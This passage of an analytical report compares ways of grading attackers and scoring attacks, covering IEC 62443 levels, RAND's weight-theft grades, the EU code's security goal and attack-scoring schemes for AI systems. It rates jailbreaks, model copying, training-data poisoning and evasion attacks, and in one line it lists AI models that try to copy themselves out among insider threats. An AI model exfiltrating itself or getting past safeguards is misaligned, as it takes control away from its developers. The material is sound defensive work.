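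An assessor then visits the running waterworks and finds all the technicians logging in through one shared account. Level 2 for identification requires the system to tell individual people apart, so the achieved level is (1,2,3,1,1,1,1), although the equipment is capable of more. The operator reaches her target only when she gives each technician a separate account. ISASecure, a certification programme, runs a scheme that checks whether the owner of an operating site has configured the available protections and is using them. A supplier's capability level is conditional, like an assume-guarantee contract, because it depends on settings that the supplier doesn't control.

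### From a type of attacker to a list of controls

The requirement about shared accounts comes from ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), the part of the series on components. At IEC security level 1, a component must be able to identify human users and check their identity, but several people may share an account. At level 2, it must recognise each person individually. At levels 3 and 4, it must also support multifactor authentication, such as a password combined with a physical token.

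Other requirements follow different patterns. The one on managing accounts is the same at all four levels. The one on authenticating devices and software starts at level 2 and becomes stricter at level 3.

*The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (ISASecure, 2024) lists 50 component requirements at level 1, 93 at level 2, 116 at level 3 and 122 at level 4. Only six requirements separate levels 3 and 4, although the assumed attacker changes greatly, from one with moderate resources to one with extended resources. A single requirement can be very demanding, so the small difference doesn't prove that level 4 is too weak, but it does raise the question of why these six would be enough. ISA explains that the drafters assigned requirements to levels using their own "knowledge and expertise".

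Dale Peterson's *Security Assurance Levels Dream or Possible Reality* (2010) compares security assurance levels with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for equipment failures. The highest safety integrity level corresponds to an expected rate of dangerous failures between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour. Security has no such data, partly because an attacker's motivation varies with the target. Peterson complained that the drafters had described four attackers without specifying which controls would stop each of them. He also complained that a vector was further from the simple number that plant operators wanted. The published standards now contain lists of controls, but they still give buyers no measured success rate for any of the four attackers.

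Under IEC 62443, the type of attacker determines a list of controls, and the assessor checks the controls on that list rather than scoring attacks as a Common Criteria evaluator would. The German railway guideline makes this difference explicit by telling users to assess the attacker they realistically expect, not what an attacker would need to succeed.

Checking a list leaves less to the assessor's judgement than scoring attacks does, but it can miss flaws. For example, a controller may support multifactor authentication but have a programming error that lets a beginner bypass it. IEC 62443 relies on the supplier's development process to prevent or catch such errors. The evaluation method for components (IEC, 2025) makes that process a prerequisite but prescribes no particular tools for vulnerability or penetration testing. A level 3 certificate is therefore good evidence that a product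 has certain features, but weaker evidence that an attacker with moderate resources would fail.

The definitions of levels 2, 3 and 4 include the attacker's motivation, which the Common Criteria doesn't score. Motivation makes little practical difference here either, because resources alone are enough to distinguish the three levels and keep them in the same order. The railway guideline doesn't grade motivation directly, on the grounds that it depends on where the attacker is and how easily investigators could trace her.

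### Should levels follow attackers or consequences?

The definitions explain what each level protects against, but not which level a zone needs. In 2015, a draft of part 3-2, on risk assessment, offered a formula. The user rates the likelihood and the impact of an incident from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get the risk R. The draft treats a risk of 4 as tolerable and sets the target level at

min(4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋),

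where the half-brackets mean rounding down. An incident that is possible (3) and would be critical (5) has a risk of 15. Dividing by 4 and subtracting a quarter gives 3.5, so the target is level 3. A trivial incident that is certain to happen and a critical one that is only remotely likely both have a risk of 5, and both lead to level 1.

Braband found several faults in this method. It multiplies ranks as if they were quantities, never justifies the choice of 4 as tolerable, and produces one value where the standard needs seven. It also bases levels on how much the operator wants to reduce a risk, whereas the rest of the series defines them by the attacker, and the draft didn't explain how to convert one to the other. The draft failed its vote, and the committee started again. The version that IEC published in 2020, which Singapore Standards' *Draft SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026) adopts unchanged,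 requires a risk assessment and a target level for each zone and conduit.

Braband would keep the attacker-based definitions and use risk as a check. The operator chooses a vector suited to the attackers she expects, looks for scenarios whose risk is still unacceptable, and raises the relevant values. He acknowledges the criticism that choosing levels by attacker capability alone may neglect other aspects of security.

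Others want to replace the attacker-based definitions. River Caudle argued in November 2025 that levels should be based on consequences instead. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes such a scale and reports that many companies already use it. Level 1 means at most a nuisance, level 2 slower or poorer production, level 3 a halt in production or damaged equipment, and level 4 a risk of death or the destruction of major equipment. A company can estimate what these outcomes would cost and compare them with its other risks, which is hard to do with a description of an attacker's skills.

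*The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443*, by Waterfall Security, a vendor of industrial security products, compares a small gin distillery with a 600-megawatt gas power plant. Sabotage at the distillery could spoil the year's only batch and bankrupt the owners, but the staff work behind a sealed door. Sabotage at the power plant could kill people and black out a large area. Waterfall Security concludes that the power plant needs the higher protection level whether the attacker is a bored amateur or a state.

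This is a good argument about target levels, but it doesn't work for capability levels. A supplier doesn't know whether a customer will use its controller to run a fountain or a furnace, so it can't declare a level that depends on the consequences of failure. It can say which controls the product has, and perhaps which attackers they should stop. Even for target levels, an engineer who knows that someone could die also needs to know who might try to get in, and from where, to decide whether a password is enough. ISA likewise treats risk as consequence multiplied by likelihood, and likelihood as depending partly on the attacker's skills, resources and motivation.

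Operators already consider consequences when they set targets. Waterfall Security itself points out that part 1-1 of the series tells them to weigh both the likelihood and the consequences of a compromise. Consequences also shape the vector. In IEC's example, a zone can have a 1 for confidentiality and a 3 for integrity if secrecy is not an objective there. The operator chooses the 1 because she has little to lose if someone reads the data, not because she expects spies to be less capable than saboteurs. A 1 in a target may therefore reflect low stakes rather than a weak attacker, and a reader who sees only the vector can't tell which.

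Defining security levels by type of attacker makes it easy to see which attackers a level leaves out. In 2024 the ISA Security Compliance Institute, which created the ISASecure certification programme and represents plant operators, suppliers and certification bodies, used this to argue that off-the-shelf components should meet at least IEC security level 2. Level 1 does not address intentional attacks, which the institute says increasingly target industrial systems. A level 1 component may leave remote sessions open indefinitely and its factory test ports unprotected. Level 2 has nearly twice as many requirements, and the institute has an interest in strict standards because of its certification programme. But anyone who expects even one deliberate attacker can still see from the definition that level 1 would not be enough without protection from elsewhere, which they could not tell from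 a scale that defined level 1 as "a nuisance".

### Revisions under way

The levels may soon change. The 2013 edition of part 3-3, which covers whole systems, is still current. But Waterfall Security reports that the chair of the ISA committee has said a revision will re-evaluate the levels because of problems like these. A European amendment to the same part, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019/prAA*, has been in preparation since June 2024.

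The part on components is further along. In March 2026 CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, circulated a draft amendment to IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* to align it with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The draft changes the descriptions of the levels and adds a mandatory evaluation method and an optional annex on "security test grades", which could give testing a larger role alongside the list of controls. The consultation closed in June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in August 2027.

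## How AI developers and security researchers describe attackers

An attacker can get harmful help from an AI model by theft or by misuse. A thief breaks into the developer's systems and copies the weights, after which she can run the model on her own machines, remove its safeguards and send as many requests as she likes. A misuser tries to get past the safeguards through the ordinary interface, such as a chat window. Theft requires skill at breaking into well-defended organisations, whereas misuse may require only a credit card and persistence. A developer that can keep out a criminal gang may still have a model that a patient teenager can persuade to give harmful help, so it needs a separate attacker class for each threat.

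### RAND's five grades of thief

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), grades people who try to steal model weights on a five-level scale of *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5. Each grade has rough upper limits. The scale leaves out people who misuse a model through its legitimate interface. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies before publishing it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions.

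| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, access to sensitive resources |
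| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

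The budget covers only the operation. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they develop, so an attack may cost them far less than it would someone starting from nothing. An OC4 operation with a $10 million budget may therefore depend on a much larger investment made years earlier.

The grades apply to operations rather than to the groups that carry them out. An attack by a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when the group has no particular target in mind, even if the same group could mount an OC3 operation against a company it was determined to steal from. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities.

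By definition, each grade includes the capacities of all the grades below it. This ranks all attackers on a single scale, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. Insiders fit the scale least well. A disgruntled researcher with $500 and a weekend would be OC1 by money and time, but she may already have access to systems that a gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND puts her in OC3 with the gang because robust defences against either require a similar investment. But the defences partly overlap at best, so a developer that has tested itself only against outsiders can't yet claim to resist OC3.

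RAND's scale also covers much more capable attackers than the Common Criteria scale does. Under the Common Criteria, an attack that takes experts four months and needs specialised equipment scores 23 points, and no level requires a product to resist attacks worth 25 or more. An OC3 gang could carry out that four-month attack, and RAND has two grades above OC3.

### What the RAND security levels promise

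Each *RAND security level*, from RAND SL1 to RAND SL5, is the protection needed against the operational capacity with the same number. The claims become more cautious at higher levels. A system at RAND SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, and one at RAND SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations. At RAND SL5, the claim that the system would thwart most OC5 operations is only plausible.

To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 ways of attacking an AI company, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Experts estimated how feasible each would be for a single operation by attackers of each grade, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed the victim was an average technology company with the defences of RAND SL1. RAND placed each defence against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for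 OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals and insiders can largely ignore them. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds of consultation.

The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, like the lists of controls in IEC 62443. That judgement is least certain for OC4 and OC5, where the stakes are highest and experts agreed much less than they did about OC1 to OC3. RAND also warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat, since national security experts said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

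The risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts. If a single OC4 operation has a 1% chance of stealing a company's weights and states make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its levels set no limit on how many a company should expect.

### Building on the scale

Companies would have to start preparing for OC5 years in advance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) of the Security Level 5 Task Force, sets out the requirements that take longest to meet, such as secure buildings and special hardware. The Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. The draft uses RAND's figures for OC5 unchanged, and is meant to give companies the option of reaching RAND SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within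 six months of deciding to. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

One of these requirements should work even if an attacker has already got in. The company would keep its weights in an isolated enclave whose outgoing connection is physically too slow to carry them away. RAND expects the weights of frontier models to take up terabytes, and at 10 kilobytes a second, sending out a single terabyte would take more than three years. This limit holds however skilled or rich the thief is. But it also applies to the company, which would have to move large files between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

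They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that RAND SL5 requires powers that only governments have, and that companies have too little incentive to pay for such protection because much of the benefit goes to society as a whole. Sella Nevo, who co-created the RAND scale, also calls for a US national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If they are right, no AI company can credibly claim to resist OC5 on its own, however much it spends.

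Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the five operational capacities to the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, rather than weights. They consulted 20 experts through a workshop and listed 44 ways to steal insights, six of them new. A researcher might give away a valuable technique in a short conversation, which isn't possible with a terabyte of weights. Experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and former employees, because they depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

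Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined a separate set of levels for insights, with the same five attackers but additional defences. The top level includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Some experts from cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical measures such as soundproofing were worthwhile, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so a company that claims to resist OC3 needs to specify what the attacker is trying to steal.

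### The security goal in the EU code of practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must write a *Security Goal*, which specifies the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may be able to do later.

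The code defines the outsiders almost exactly as RAND defines an OC3 gang, except that the budget is in euros. They are comparable to ten experienced professionals who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include disgruntled staff, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

This sets a minimum of roughly RAND SL3. The code doesn't explicitly list states among the attackers, so a company that expects no state to attack could leave them out. But the company has to report its security goal to the EU's AI Office and explain how its measures meet that goal, so officials can see whom it has left out. The security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. They also end once the company has published the model's weights or securely deleted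 them.

The code is less specific about misusers. It gives no figures for their skill, time or money, so companies have to supply their own. It does require safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Evaluators must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the misusers in the relevant risk scenario.

### Misusers in developers' safety policies

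Companies' own descriptions of misusers vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The survey covers two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It uses the versions in force on 21 April 2026, and these are some of the results:

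| Developer and date of policy | Attackers seeking weapons | Attackers seeking to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; at a higher threshold, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | None |
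| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert, or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled people with a scientific education; experts with a PhD-level education | Ranges from "a low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
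| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background; experts | "unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, February 2025; NAVER, August 2024; Nvidia, February 2025 | None | None |

Google DeepMind distinguishes people who would misuse a model from people who would steal its weights. According to its policy, those who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group.

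The same word can describe different attackers. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background in a relevant field, whereas the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues may have no experience in the field. Safeguards that stop a novice with no experience might not stop one with a technical background. "Well-resourced" is even vaguer, because it could mean having $100,000 or $100 million.

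Magic's description is the most specific, with limits on skill, time and computing power. Its attacker is a lone student with $1 million and three months, who doesn't clearly fit any of RAND's levels. A student working alone is closest to OC1 or OC2, but the money and time match those of an OC3 gang. Such attackers may become more common if they can buy help from AI instead of hiring staff.

Even a precise description of an attacker doesn't necessarily define the attackers that safeguards must resist. Zhang explains that these policies are conditional commitments, in which a company promises stronger safeguards if a model becomes capable enough to cross a threshold. Magic uses its undergraduate in such a threshold, asking whether its model would give this student a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. If so, the company knows that the model is dangerous in the student's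 hands, but not whether the student could get past the safeguards, because someone who knows little about power grids might be excellent at jailbreaking.

Vague descriptions of attackers also make tests hard to interpret. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI write in their policies that evaluations should reflect what real attackers can do, but Zhang argues that nobody can check whether they do unless the policy specifies who the attackers are. For example, the number of attempts a tester should give a model at a harmful task depends on how much time and money the attacker has. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the model has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 95% chance in 100.

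Zhang also found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not published descriptions of attackers. These developers especially need such descriptions because they cannot recall a model or add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Zhang's six attributes, applied to one attacker

Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by six attributes. Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, which allows 12,500 combinations. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. She works alone, has little money and has been pursuing her plan for several months.

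| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI models | S1: writes prompts in existing products | S5: makes breakthroughs in the field | S2: runs and controls her own copy of a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1: none that is relevant | P5: intuitive mastery | P3: some specific expertise, enough to plan an approach |
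| Organisational capacity | C1: one person or a very small group | C5: an institution with 100 or more members | C1 |
| Operational infrastructure | I1: publicly available resources | I4: large facilities that can operate for a long time | I2: restricted facilities that somebody else controls |
| Financial capacity | F1: less than $1,000 | F5: more than $10 million | F1 |
| Time horizon | T1: less than a day | T5: more than six months | T4: one to six months |

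Her infrastructure is I2 because she uses a shared university laboratory. The laboratory isn't open to the public, which rules out I1. The university could also withdraw her access, which rules out I3, the tier for people who own their infrastructure. Her full profile is (S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4).

The profile affects how a developer should test its model. The researcher already knows a lot of microbiology, so a quiz on textbook facts would reveal little about how much the model helps her. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help her plan and organise, using participants with PhDs rather than second-year undergraduates. A developer that described her only as "moderately capable" might choose the wrong test and the wrong participants.

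However, her tier for technical sophistication doesn't match the description. Zhang describes her as having little experience of AI beyond basic consumer products, which fits S1, but assigns her S2. The difference matters because an attacker at S2 can run an open-weight model on her own computer, where no company monitors her requests. The second example, a criminal gang of five, has a similar mismatch, since the gang rents its infrastructure but is assigned I3, the tier for attackers who own and control theirs.

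If the taxonomy's author can assign tiers that don't fit the descriptions, other people probably will too. Zhang evaluated the taxonomy against a published checklist but didn't report testing whether different raters would give the same attacker the same tiers. Researchers could test this by having several people independently rate 50 written descriptions and counting how often they agree.

The tiers come from existing research on terrorism, biological weapons and hacking. Zhang based the financial tiers on what past attacks cost. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. For the time tiers, Zhang combined data on how long terrorists planned their attacks with data on how long hackers stayed inside a network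 undetected. Zhang acknowledges that planning an attack and hiding in a network are different phases and treats both only as rough guides.

Zhang wants companies to publish such profiles in their safety policies and to describe in each model's documentation how their tests reflected all six attributes. Independent auditors would check that the tests matched the profiles, and a public register would record both. This would stop a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that it had only been worried about weaker attackers. It would also show when two companies' results were not comparable because they had tested for different attackers.

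A profile can also define a class of attackers if each tier is treated as an upper limit. The class defined by the researcher's profile wouldn't include the criminal gang, which has less time and domain knowledge than the researcher but more money, people and technical skill.

Such a class would still be incomplete for a claim about safeguards, because none of the six attributes covers what the developer allows the attacker to do. Two researchers who match on all six could have very different chances of success if one loses her account after 50 suspicious requests and the other can send 50,000, or if only one is allowed to fine-tune the model.

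## Schemes that already score attacks on AI systems

Since 2021, several groups have published schemes for scoring attacks on machine-learning systems. Anyone who scores an attack has to specify what access it needs, which descriptions of attackers often leave out. Most of these schemes combine the effort an attack takes with the harm it would do, and none of those described here leads to a certificate. But Common Criteria evaluators do rate attacks on one type of pattern-recognition system, the fingerprint reader.

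### The French scale of technical ease

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) is a white paper by a joint working group of two French organisations, Campus Cyber for cybersecurity and Hub France IA for AI. It includes fact sheets on attacks such as corrupting a model's training data. Each sheet rates the attack's impact and its *technical ease* separately. Technical ease is the average of five criteria, each scored from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy).

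| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Several weeks to several months | Several days to a week | A few hours to a day |
| Resources | Considerable, typical of states | Some people, money and equipment, typical of organised groups | Nothing in particular, so amateurs can manage |
| Expertise | Very advanced or specific skills, or purpose-built tools | Simple techniques or public tools | No particular skills or tools |
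| Knowledge of the system | Complete knowledge of how the model fits into its surroundings | Some knowledge of the model or its surroundings | None |
| Access | A privileged account, such as an administrator's | An ordinary internal account | Open to the general public |

The working group rounds the average to the nearest whole number, where 1 means low technical ease, 2 medium and 3 high. A total of 5 to 7 points is therefore low, 8 to 12 medium and 13 to 15 high. These are two of its ratings:

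| Criterion | Jailbreaking a language model | Copying a model by querying it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 3 | 1 |
| Resources | 3 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the system | 3 | 3 |
| Access | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Technical ease | High | Medium |

Both ratings cover a whole category of attack rather than attacks on a particular product, so the French sheet on jailbreaking can't show that one model is harder to jailbreak than another. A single rating can also hide large differences within its category. The sheet on copying models assumes weeks or months of expert work, but one of its examples is a team that recovered part of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

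The five criteria resemble the five Common Criteria factors but measure somewhat different things. *Time spent* is coarser than elapsed time. Attacks that take two months and six months both score 1 on the French scale, while the Common Criteria give them 7 and 17 points. *Expertise* includes the tools an attacker needs, which the Common Criteria count separately as equipment. *Resources* is broader than equipment because it also covers money, people and how motivated and organised the attackers must be.

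On the French scale, *knowledge* measures how much the attacker must know about the system, whereas the Common Criteria measure how closely the developer guards that information. If an attack requires complete knowledge of a fully public system, a literal reading of the French scale gives this factor the hardest rating, but it adds nothing to the score under the Common Criteria.

On the French scale, *access* covers the type of account an attacker needs. The corresponding Common Criteria factor, window of opportunity, covers how long she needs access, how many copies of the product she uses up and whether anyone might notice. If a model is open to the public, a jailbreak that takes ten requests and one that takes a million both score 3 for access. The French scale therefore doesn't account for the number of requests, although several of the sheets recommend limiting requests as a defence.

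The French scale also gives little weight to a single large obstacle. An attack that is as easy as possible on four criteria and as hard as possible on the fifth averages 2.6, which rounds to high. This happens in the sheet on tampering with the database from which a model looks up information. The attack requires a privileged internal account, yet it gets the same overall rating as a jailbreak that anyone can try. In the Common Criteria, a need for critical inside knowledge adds 11 points, which alone lifts an otherwise trivial attack out of the lowest band.

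Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe this type of analysis as "purely subjective" and ask readers to adapt the scales to their own organisations. Ratings can vary even between their own examples. To explain the formula, they give 3 on every criterion to an attack that corrupts a public chatbot which learns from its users. In their sheet on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in this way in 2016, they give only 2 for resources and 2 for access. This lowers the average from 3 to 2.6, though the attack is still rated high.

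### FRAME and its published success rates

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) scores attacks on a particular system by a particular type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about what this attacker could do, for example whether they could alter the training data or see the model's confidence in its answers. The method converts each of the owner's answers to a number between 0 and 1.

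FRAME scores each type of attack by multiplying the numbers for all the conditions that the attack requires. If one condition is impossible, the score is zero, and the other conditions can't offset it as they can on the French scale, which takes an average. Extra rules exclude attacks that need more access than the attacker has. For instance, if she sees only the model's decisions, any attack that relies on output probabilities or weights scores zero.

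FRAME then rescales this feasibility score and multiplies it by the success rate of similar attacks in published research. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as submitting an altered image, and physical ones, such as placing an altered object in front of a camera. Suppose the digital attack has a feasibility of 0.9 and a success rate of 80%, and the physical attack has a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 40%. Their likelihoods are 0.72 and 0.20, and the combined likelihood is 1 − (0.28 × 0.80), or about 0.78. If the impact is 0.7, the final risk score is 5.4 out of 10.

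The rescaling sets the most feasible attack on a system to 1 and the least feasible to 0, so a score shows only how feasible an attack is relative to the others on that system. If a new identity check halved the feasibility of every attack, the rescaled values would hardly change. The method can help an owner decide which attack to worry about first, but it can't establish that a system resists attackers up to a certain strength, because some attack will score 1 even on a very secure system.

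FRAME's success rates come from a dataset that Shapira and colleagues compiled by having ChatGPT-4o extract results from research papers published since 2010. They checked 50 random records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers. When no record closely matches the system being scored, FRAME uses less similar records and gives them less weight, so a language model's score could depend partly on attacks against image classifiers.

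They tried the method on six real systems, including an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. For the review model, the attacker posed as a buyer. Repeatedly adjusting reviews until they ranked where the attacker wanted scored highest, at 5.98, and copying the model scored fifth highest, at 2.68. Across the six systems, the developers agreed with the rankings, and three experts, working as a group, rated the rankings' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average.

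The experts saw the rankings before they judged them, which weakens this validation. It would be more convincing if they had independently ranked the attacks in the same order, or if someone had carried out the attacks and measured the effort. The experts also wanted the questionnaire to ask about the number of queries, since monitoring might catch an attacker who sends too many.

The researchers also used FRAME to show the benefit of a defence, but their formula overstates it. They assumed that retraining would cut the success rate of the top attack on the review model to 30%, so they multiplied the attack's score by 0.3, reducing it from 5.98 to 1.80. But the original score already included the success rate before retraining. If that rate was 60%, retraining would halve it, and the new score should be about 3.

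### Earlier work on weights and queries

An older scheme derives the weight of each factor from expert judgments, whereas CCMB set the weights for the Common Criteria without giving a derivation. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, asked eight experts to compare requirements two at a time. For example, the experts judged whether an attacker would find it harder to get data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. The researchers used a standard procedure to turn these comparisons into weights. If an expert's answers were too inconsistent with one another, they asked the expert to revise them.

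The experts considered access to the deployed model file the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain. Their agreement was fairly close, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). However, that statistic measures agreement on the order of difficulty, while a points table requires agreement on how much harder one thing is than another. Two experts can agree that stealing the model is harder than finding similar data but disagree about whether it is twice or 20 times as hard.

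Bitton and colleagues used the weights to calculate a severity score, which combines what the attacker needs with the attack's impact, complexity and success rate. Some attacks scored among the highest because the attacker needs to see only the model's decisions. Corrupting the training data scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker must first be able to change that data. A middling score can therefore describe either an easy, fairly harmless attack or a difficult, devastating one, so the score alone is not enough to set an upper limit on attackers' capability.

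*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) includes query budgets. An *evasion attack* alters an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it. An *attack tree* is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible routes to it below. Yamaguchi used these trees to calculate the probability of a successful attack and the minimum number of queries for three image classifiers. The minimum was 215 queries for a classifier that recognises road signs.

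A second classifier, which identifies items of clothing, had an attack probability of about 0.1%. Yamaguchi then assumed that the operator would block any account that sent more than the minimum number of queries calculated from the tree, which reduced the probability to about 1/37 of the original. Training the classifier to withstand altered images, on its own, raised the probability by half because one of the query-based attacks became more successful. Combining this training with the query limit reduced the probability to about 1/80 of the original.

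These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Yamaguchi measured how often altered images fooled the classifiers, using 50 test images, but assumed probabilities between 1% and 10% for the other steps of an attack. The calculation also assigns a fixed share of attackers to each route, for example 60% to repeated queries. If the operator closes that route, the calculation counts those attackers as failures, although real attackers could open more accounts or try something else. Common Criteria evaluators avoid this problem by basing the verdict on the easiest route that remains.

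### How evaluators rate a fake finger

A fingerprint reader compares a new print with a stored one and accepts the person if the two are similar enough, so it can make mistakes even when its software works as designed, much as an AI model can. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre and the Autonomous University of Madrid wrote *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), a non-binding Common Criteria guide to rating attacks on these readers.

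The scheme uses the ordinary points for each factor, but evaluators score each attack twice, once for *discovery* (working it out for the first time) and once for *reuse* (repeating it from instructions), and add the two scores. Because this produces higher totals, the thresholds are higher too. A reader resists a Basic attacker only if every successful attack scores at least 20, and a High attacker only if every one scores more than 42.

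The guide's examples include an attacker who has a mould of a legitimate user's finger and makes a copy from it. The first fingerprint reader below has no protection against fakes, while the second has *liveness detection*, which checks whether the finger belongs to a living person.

| Factor | No liveness detection | Liveness detection |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: time | Up to a week, 1 | Up to two weeks, 2 |
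| Discovery: expertise | Layman, 0 | Proficient, 3 |
| Discovery: knowledge | Public, 0 | Not quite restricted, 2 |
| Discovery: opportunity | Unlimited, 0 | Not quite moderate, 3 |
| Discovery: equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Reuse: all factors | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 10 |

Both readers fail at every level. Five of the second reader's ten points, those for knowledge and opportunity, come from the assumption that the manufacturer sells it only to institutions, rather than from liveness detection. Restricted sales make it harder for an attacker to get a reader to practise on. All ten points are for discovering the attack. Repeating it scores nothing, because a layman with good instructions can do it within a day. According to the guide, to resist a Basic attacker, a reader would need protection that takes a skilled person between two weeks and a month to defeat, requires sensitive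 information about the product, and still demands skill when someone repeats the attack.

The guide also explains how to measure an attack's success rate. If fake fingers open nine out of ten accounts, four of them after three attempts and five after two, the success rate is 90% and the average is 2.4 attempts per opened account. But evaluators don't need these figures if they find one type of fake that opens a few accounts almost at the first attempt. The reader then fails, even if it stops fakes made from every other material. The guide calls such a fake a "golden fake", and it is much like a universal jailbreak.

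Evaluators must also know how often the biometric reader accepts the wrong person when nobody is using a fake. In the example without liveness detection, this happens in 0.1% of attempts. A manufacturer can reduce this rate by requiring a closer match, but the reader will then turn away more legitimate users. Common Criteria therefore expects the laboratory to check the manufacturer's error rates and fix the setting before it rates any attacks. AI safeguards involve the same trade-off, because a stricter filter blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A developer could get a good rating with a filter too strict for customers to accept, then sell the model with a looser one.

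A newer international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security* (ISO/IEC 19989, 2020), adds requirements for biometric systems to the Common Criteria, with separate rules for error rates and attacks. Part 3 covers *presentation attacks*, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as an artificial fingerprint or a mask. The standard sets minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for the ordinary tests. Evaluators then try variations of the fakes and rate any vulnerabilities by attack potential. This partly makes up for the lack of a success probability in the points total. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists worked examples that include a simple system with no protection against fakes and two fingerprint systems, one with ordinary protection and one with advanced.

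*Standardisation on PAD* (Busch, 2017) quotes a related standard that defines a "species" of fakes as those made by a common production method. Grouping fakes this way matters because a biometric reader that stops 99% of all fakes in a test might still accept every fake of one species, and an attacker would choose that one. An average success rate over many jailbreaks can hide the same weakness in an AI system.

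### Certifying AI models by attacker level

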